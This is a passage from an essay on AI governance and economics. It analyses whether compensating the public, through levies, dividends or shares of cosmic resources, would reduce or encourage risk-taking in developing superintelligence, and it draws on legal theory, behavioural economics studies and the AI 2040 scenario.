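The greatest difficulty is deciding how to count digital claimants. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the possibility that people could mass-produce digital minds with stronger claims to resources than any human has. Suppose a company runs a billion short-lived copies of one system every day and deletes them all. If every deletion counts as a death, the total passes the present generation's 820 million expected deaths within the first day. If all the copies share one claim, as Bostrom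 and Shulman suggest closely related systems might share some rights, the company has only one claimant to compensate.

Counting each copy separately would also reward whoever made the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem for elections, where a digital voter could multiply its votes by copying itself. One solution they mention is to divide the original's voting power between it and its copies. Compensation could work the same way. If a system copied itself a million times, each copy would have a millionth of the original claim. That would be fair to humans, but perhaps not to the copies if each separately faces deletion.

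## Whether promising compensation would encourage more risk

If each copy of an AI system had its own claim to compensation, companies would have a reason to make more copies. People might also act differently if they expected payment for living through the AI transition. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described a small example of this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When six daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late arrivals roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently now felt they were paying for her time.

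An AI company that had promised everyone a share of the cosmos might likewise come to feel that the promise gave it the right to endanger them.

### Rights with a price and rights without one

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect what belongs to you. Under a property rule, others can take it only if you agree to the price. Under a liability rule, they can take or damage it without asking, as long as they pay what a court or other public body decides it is worth. The law can also make something inalienable, so you can't sell it even if you want to, as with your freedom.

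Accidents usually fall under a liability rule because drivers can't find everyone they might hit and agree on a price in advance. Calabresi and Melamed argued that thieves go to prison, rather than just paying for what they took, because otherwise anyone could turn an owner's right to refuse a sale into a right to be paid the market price.

AI developers, like drivers, can't negotiate with everyone they put at risk. Any of 8.2 billion people could hold out for an enormous sum, which seems to favour charging developers a fee over requiring everyone's consent. But a liability rule also needs a credible estimate of the loss and someone left to collect compensation, and there would be neither in the case of extinction. The law also prohibits some dangerous driving even when the driver can pay for the harm. Someone who races through a school playground commits a crime even if he offers to pay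 every family.

For large risks, charging a fee and requiring consent would have much the same effect, because a levy for the full cost of even a 1% risk would amount to a ban. The two rules differ in practice when the fee is far too low or the company can pay it later out of its winnings. Governments could combine them by forbidding projects above a certain level of risk unless the public agreed, and charging for any remaining risk.

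### Offsetting a risk and paying for it

The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) that you can sometimes, but not always, make a dangerous act permissible by doing something else that reduces danger by the same amount. Their argument matters for people who fly and then pay to remove as much carbon from the air as their flight emitted.

If a factory puts a chemical into a river but first removes the same amount upstream, nobody who drinks the water is in more danger than before, and it is hard to see what they could complain about. But suppose the housemate who played Russian roulette on the sleeping woman had also paid for an operation that removed a stranger's one-in-six chance of death. The total danger would be the same, but the sleeper would still have a complaint, because she would be bearing a risk for someone else's benefit.

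Extinction risk is more like the river, because everyone shares it. If an AI company adds one percentage point to the risk and funds research that takes one point off the risk from its rivals, each person's chance of survival is unchanged. This could justify the company's project better than any promise of stars, but only if the research works and nobody would otherwise have done it. People could also ask why the company didn't fund the research without adding the danger, which would have made them safer. Whether that complaint is fair depends on whether the company had a duty to make them safer.

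Compensation does not offset a risk in this sense, because a richer person is just as likely to die. It can make the risk permissible if the person agrees to bear it for that payment. On McCarthy's theory, it might also do so if it leaves the person's prospects no worse. Otherwise it only helps to repair a wrong, and it gives the payer no right to do the same thing again. A government that promised compensation could make this clear by keeping its safety rules and penalties in full force. The parents in Haifa might have been late less often if the centres had refused to keep children after hours instead of only charging for it.

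### Why a share of the winnings doesn't slow anyone down

Imagine a company choosing between two ways to build superintelligence. The fast way wins 100 if it works but has a 20% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 80. The slow way wins only 80, perhaps because rivals take some of the market, but has a 5% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 76. A company that cares only about its winnings will choose the fast way.

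If the company has to give the public half of any winnings, the expected values fall to 40 and 38. The fast way is still ahead, and would be if the public took 10% or 90%, because taking the same fraction of both can't change their order. A fixed payment to survivors strengthens the incentive to take the risk. If the company owes 40 after any success, the fast way is worth 48 and the slow way 38, so the lead grows from 4 without compensation to 10. It grows because a company that takes more risk is less likely to survive to make the payment.

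Charging the company for the risk in advance reverses the ranking of the fast and slow ways. If the charge is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, the company pays 20 for the fast way and 5 for the slow one.

| Payment | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 76 |
| Half of any winnings | 40 | 38 |
| A fixed 40 after success | 48 | 38 |
| 100 times the risk, in advance | 60 | 71 |

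The timing of the payment matters less here than whether companies that take more risk pay more. If the company paid the same charges of 20 and 5 only after succeeding, the fast way would be worth 64 and the slow way about 71, so even a survivors-only payment can discourage risk. Collecting the payment beforehand is still better, because people get the money while they are in danger and the company can't run up a debt it can't pay.

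Any such levy requires an agreed estimate of the risk, though not an exact one. In this example, the charge makes the slow way more attractive as long as the regulator thinks the fast way is more than four percentage points riskier. But if the regulator puts both risks at a tenth of their true size, the charges are 2 and 0.5, and the fast way stays ahead by 78 to 75.5. Companies would have a reason to argue for low estimates, and perhaps to avoid research that might raise them. A regulator could instead charge for things it can observe, such as releasing a system before independent testers have finished testing it. That would be easier to enforce, though companies would then work on passing the tests.

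The example also leaves out that the company's owners would die in a catastrophe. If they value staying alive at more than about 27, on the scale where the fast project wins 100, they should choose the slow way even without a levy. Some may still choose speed because they think the danger is much smaller than the regulator does. Others may fear that a rival will win everything if they slow down, and for the levy to work on them, it would need to apply to the rival too.

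### Offers that people refuse

Offering people compensation may also make them less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). At first, 50.8% said they would accept the site. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if every resident received a yearly payment, which ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500, and acceptance fell to 24.6%.

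The size of the offer made no clear difference. When the interviewers raised it for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind, so the villagers were probably not just holding out for more. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that the money weakened this motive. In a second survey, in six communities elsewhere in Switzerland, acceptance fell from about 41% to 27% when compensation was offered.

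But in 1994 Wolfenschiessen's citizens voted by roughly three to two to accept the site, after the developer had promised the community about $3 million a year. Voters in the wider canton blocked the project the following year. A real vote, months of discussion and payments to the community instead of to individuals may all have made a difference. *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), by Carol Mansfield and colleagues, supports the last explanation, since it found that people tend to prefer public goods to cash as compensation for harms to a community. Offering money doesn't always reduce support, either. In a Nevada survey that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1990, large tax rebates for accepting a nuclear waste site had no significant effect on support.

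We can't safely predict from the Swiss case that people will reject AI if offered a share of the cosmos. Switzerland's nuclear waste had to go somewhere, so a village that took it was doing the country a service. Nobody has a duty to accept superintelligence. If people don't feel such a duty, there is little sense of obligation for money to crowd out, and an offer may make them more willing to accept the risk.

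### Offers that buy support for haste

Generous payments could therefore make the public too willing to accept danger. In *AI 2040*, a scenario for a safer transition, voters adopt a yearly "citizen's dividend" for everyone once AI can do most white-collar jobs. The dividend is tied to the supply of computing power and rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China have agreed to limit AI progress, but voters whose income depends on computing power have a reason to want the limits loosened.

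The same money could also help people accept a slowdown. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 would reduce some important political risks, and an almost complete pause, with much slower growth, would probably be less stable. This is plausible, because people who are already comfortable have less to gain from rushing. A dividend that didn't depend on how fast developers moved would keep this advantage without giving voters a financial reason to want faster development.

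A promise of cosmic resources raises a similar problem if it covers only people who are alive when the transition happens. A man with a 10% chance of dying each year would have a 10% chance of losing his share for every year that developers waited. The promise would give old and sick people another reason to want the transition soon. Governments could avoid this by fixing each person's claim on the day they make the promise and letting heirs collect it. The man might still want new medicine quickly, but a delay would no longer threaten his share.

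A government or company might also offer payment on condition that people gave up any right to object. Even $1,000 would be a lot of money for many of the world's poorest people. The girl in Azerbaijan should be able to take the money and still oppose the project, because otherwise her poverty would let them buy her consent for very little.

### Four rules for dividing the future

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has compared four rules for dividing resources after a successful transition, partly by what each would encourage people to do beforehand. In the table, "aligned" AI means AI that reliably acts on good values.

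| Who gets the resources | Likely effect beforehand |
|---|---|
| Those who already control AI and other resources | People compete for control of AI and neglect safety |
| Everyone alive, equally | People try to have more children and to spread their own ideals |
| Aligned AI, which uses them wherever they do most good | People get no special reward for helping |
| People in proportion to the good they did | People try to do good |

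The rule of equal shares for the living is close to what the risk-bearing argument supports. Hubinger rejects it because it would make present people oligarchs over everyone born later. He prefers some combination of the last two rules, but expects an aligned superintelligence could find something better than any of them.

One critic, who defended equal shares, replied that people alive now have no reason to give up their claims for the sake of other people's utilitarianism. The same critic thought too little time remained before the transition for competition over numbers to matter much. That seems right about children, since births add only about 1.6% to the world's population each year. Another critic pointed out that leaving everything to an AI with no special concern for existing people might give selfish people a strong reason to prevent it, because the AI might find a better use for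 the matter they are made of.

Rewarding people for the good they did can encourage reckless gambles, even though it seems to create the best incentives. In one critic's example, a researcher can run her own project, with a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that she saves the world. If she stands aside, there is an 85% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that somebody else saves the world. Standing aside is better for everyone, but she can earn the reward only by running the project, and if it fails, nobody will be left to blame her.

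One suggested remedy was to start everyone with an equal share and reduce it by how much danger they caused. A person whose actions led to extinction in two-thirds of possible outcomes would keep a third of their share. The critic answered that this might not work, because much of the uncertainty about an AI system is about whether its design is sound. A design that turns out to be safe may have been safe in nearly every possible outcome, so a reckless builder who got lucky would keep almost everything. The penalty would have to depend on the risk estimate that the evidence justified at the time, and people would again have to agree on that estimate.

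A cap on rewards is simpler. If the person who saved the world got about the same as anyone else among the most helpful 1% of people, she would gain little by insisting on being the one to do it. A cap would also weaken the incentive to make large sacrifices, but people who would risk their lives to prevent extinction would probably do so without being promised a galaxy.

### The division of space in *AI 2040*

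The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen and five other forecasters and AI researchers, contains a more detailed plan. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space describe how people might divide the cosmos. Alexander reports that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

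Under the plan, everyone receives a claim to roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and can sell it, though the supplement discusses a waiting period. The plan also sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. If a million people qualified, each would get a hundred billion stars on the lower estimate of cosmic resources, about as many as are in the Milky Way. That is roughly 900 times what each living person would get from an equal division of the other 90%.

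A reward this large might still do little to change people's behavior. On a bounded utility curve, someone who already expects a hundred million stars gains almost nothing from having 900 times as many. The reward would appeal more to people who want to shape the distant future according to their own ideals, who may not be the people anyone would choose to reward. Critics have also objected that the scheme would be easy to game, since people would look for ways to appear altruistic, while those who feared being left behind would go on accumulating wealth.

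Selling the claims creates another incentive problem. If Earth's wealth can buy galaxies, the people with the most money when superintelligence arrives could end up owning much of the universe. One critic argues that this gives everyone a reason to amass as much wealth as they can beforehand, take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that might delay their profits. The supplement warns of a version of this danger: if people expect the division to depend on bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

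We don't know how many people would sell their claims. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that Earth has enough money to buy more than a small minority of them. This is a fair point if people ask for high prices, since all the world's private wealth comes to about $61,000 per claim. But poor people might sell for much less. At $1,000 each, the claims of the poorest half of humanity would cost about $4 trillion. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many Russians quickly sold their vouchers for shares in state companies, and a few people gained control of much of the economy. Sales would be less of a problem if they began only after everyone was receiving a large dividend, because nobody would then need to sell their claim to pay the rent.

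The critic would go further and ban sales altogether, making the claims inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's sense. People would then have no reason to hoard money to buy galaxies, but they also couldn't make harmless exchanges, such as trading distant stars for nearer ones. The critic also proposes allocating only the nearest resources at first and leaving the rest for later competitions or public decisions. The supplement similarly considers distributing 10% immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also recommends delaying decisions about space. Delay leaves room to correct mistakes and makes seizing power before the transition less rewarding. But governments worried about losing the AI race may want a firm promise now.

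The commenter who doubted that many people could sell also objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The replies are that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that people who once fought wars over religion did better after they agreed to tolerate each other. A group that expected to be excluded from the stars because of its beliefs would also have a strong reason to build superintelligence first, which is another reason not to exclude such groups.

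### Making it safe to lose

A promise to share the gains can reduce risk-taking in a race if it changes what the losers get. Consider two companies competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 47.5. A company that rushes while its rival is careful is certain to win if there is no catastrophe, but it raises the risk to 20%, so it can expect 80. If both rush, each can expect 40. Each company therefore does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were careful.

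Now suppose the companies agree that the loser will receive 45% of the prize. A company that rushes alone can expect 44, less than the 47.5 it would get if both were careful. If it trusts its rival to be careful, it no longer has a reason to rush. If it expects its rival to rush, it still does slightly better by rushing, expecting 40 instead of 36. If the loser gets half, rushing no longer has this advantage.

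Giving half the prize to the public wouldn't have this effect, because it would halve every figure. Equal shares for all living people would therefore do little to restrain companies, but they might restrain governments, which have some reason to care what their citizens receive. If every Chinese and American citizen will get the same number of stars whichever country builds superintelligence first, neither government can win more stars for its people by rushing. A country sure of a fifth of the cosmos also has little reason to risk its survival for the other four-fifths. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises this possibility when it asks whether the losing countries would merely be billionaires in a world of trillionaires.

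In Alexander's account of the plan, other countries follow the American and Chinese rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth. Alexander argues that AI could produce a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. But governments also race because they fear being dominated, and a share of space would not protect them from that. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests commitments to respect other countries' sovereignty after the development of human-level AI, so that they feel less need to build it themselves. For a government that fears conquest, such a commitment might be a stronger reason not to race than a share of space, however large. Critics of the plan worry that guaranteeing part of space to an autocracy could let it rule there forever. Giving the claims to citizens instead of governments would help only if those citizens were free to leave.

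All of this depends on governments believing the promise. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who expect to trade AI company shares for galaxies lack imagination, and that property rights probably won't survive the transition. A country that builds superintelligence first may also see no reason to share afterwards, when nobody can force it to. Countries would therefore have to make a binding promise before anyone knows which of them will build it first.

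The space supplement suggests one way to enforce claims between the stars, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that stopped colonists from seizing resources that belonged to others, which might also prevent a wasteful race for unclaimed galaxies. But Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a few narrow rules, and nobody can give such guarantees today. Until someone can, promising distant galaxies will probably do less to calm the AI race than agreeing to share AI systems, medicine and money that countries can start using before the transition ends.

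Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warned that a levy on risk can go wrong in the opposite way, by stopping projects that ought to go ahead. If the levy were set at 100 times the probability of catastrophe, the developer of a project with a 12% chance of catastrophe would pay 12. A developer who expected to earn only 10 from the project would abandon it, even if its cures would have been worth 200 to everyone else.

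The obvious correction is to pay developers for the benefits they bring to others, but they would then exaggerate those benefits, just as they would play down the risks. A regulator could guard against this by giving credit only for benefits a company had bound itself to deliver. A company that guaranteed its new medicines to everyone would pay a lower levy than one that meant to sell them only to the rich. The lower levy would give the company a financial reason to make sure the girl in Azerbaijan got the treatment.
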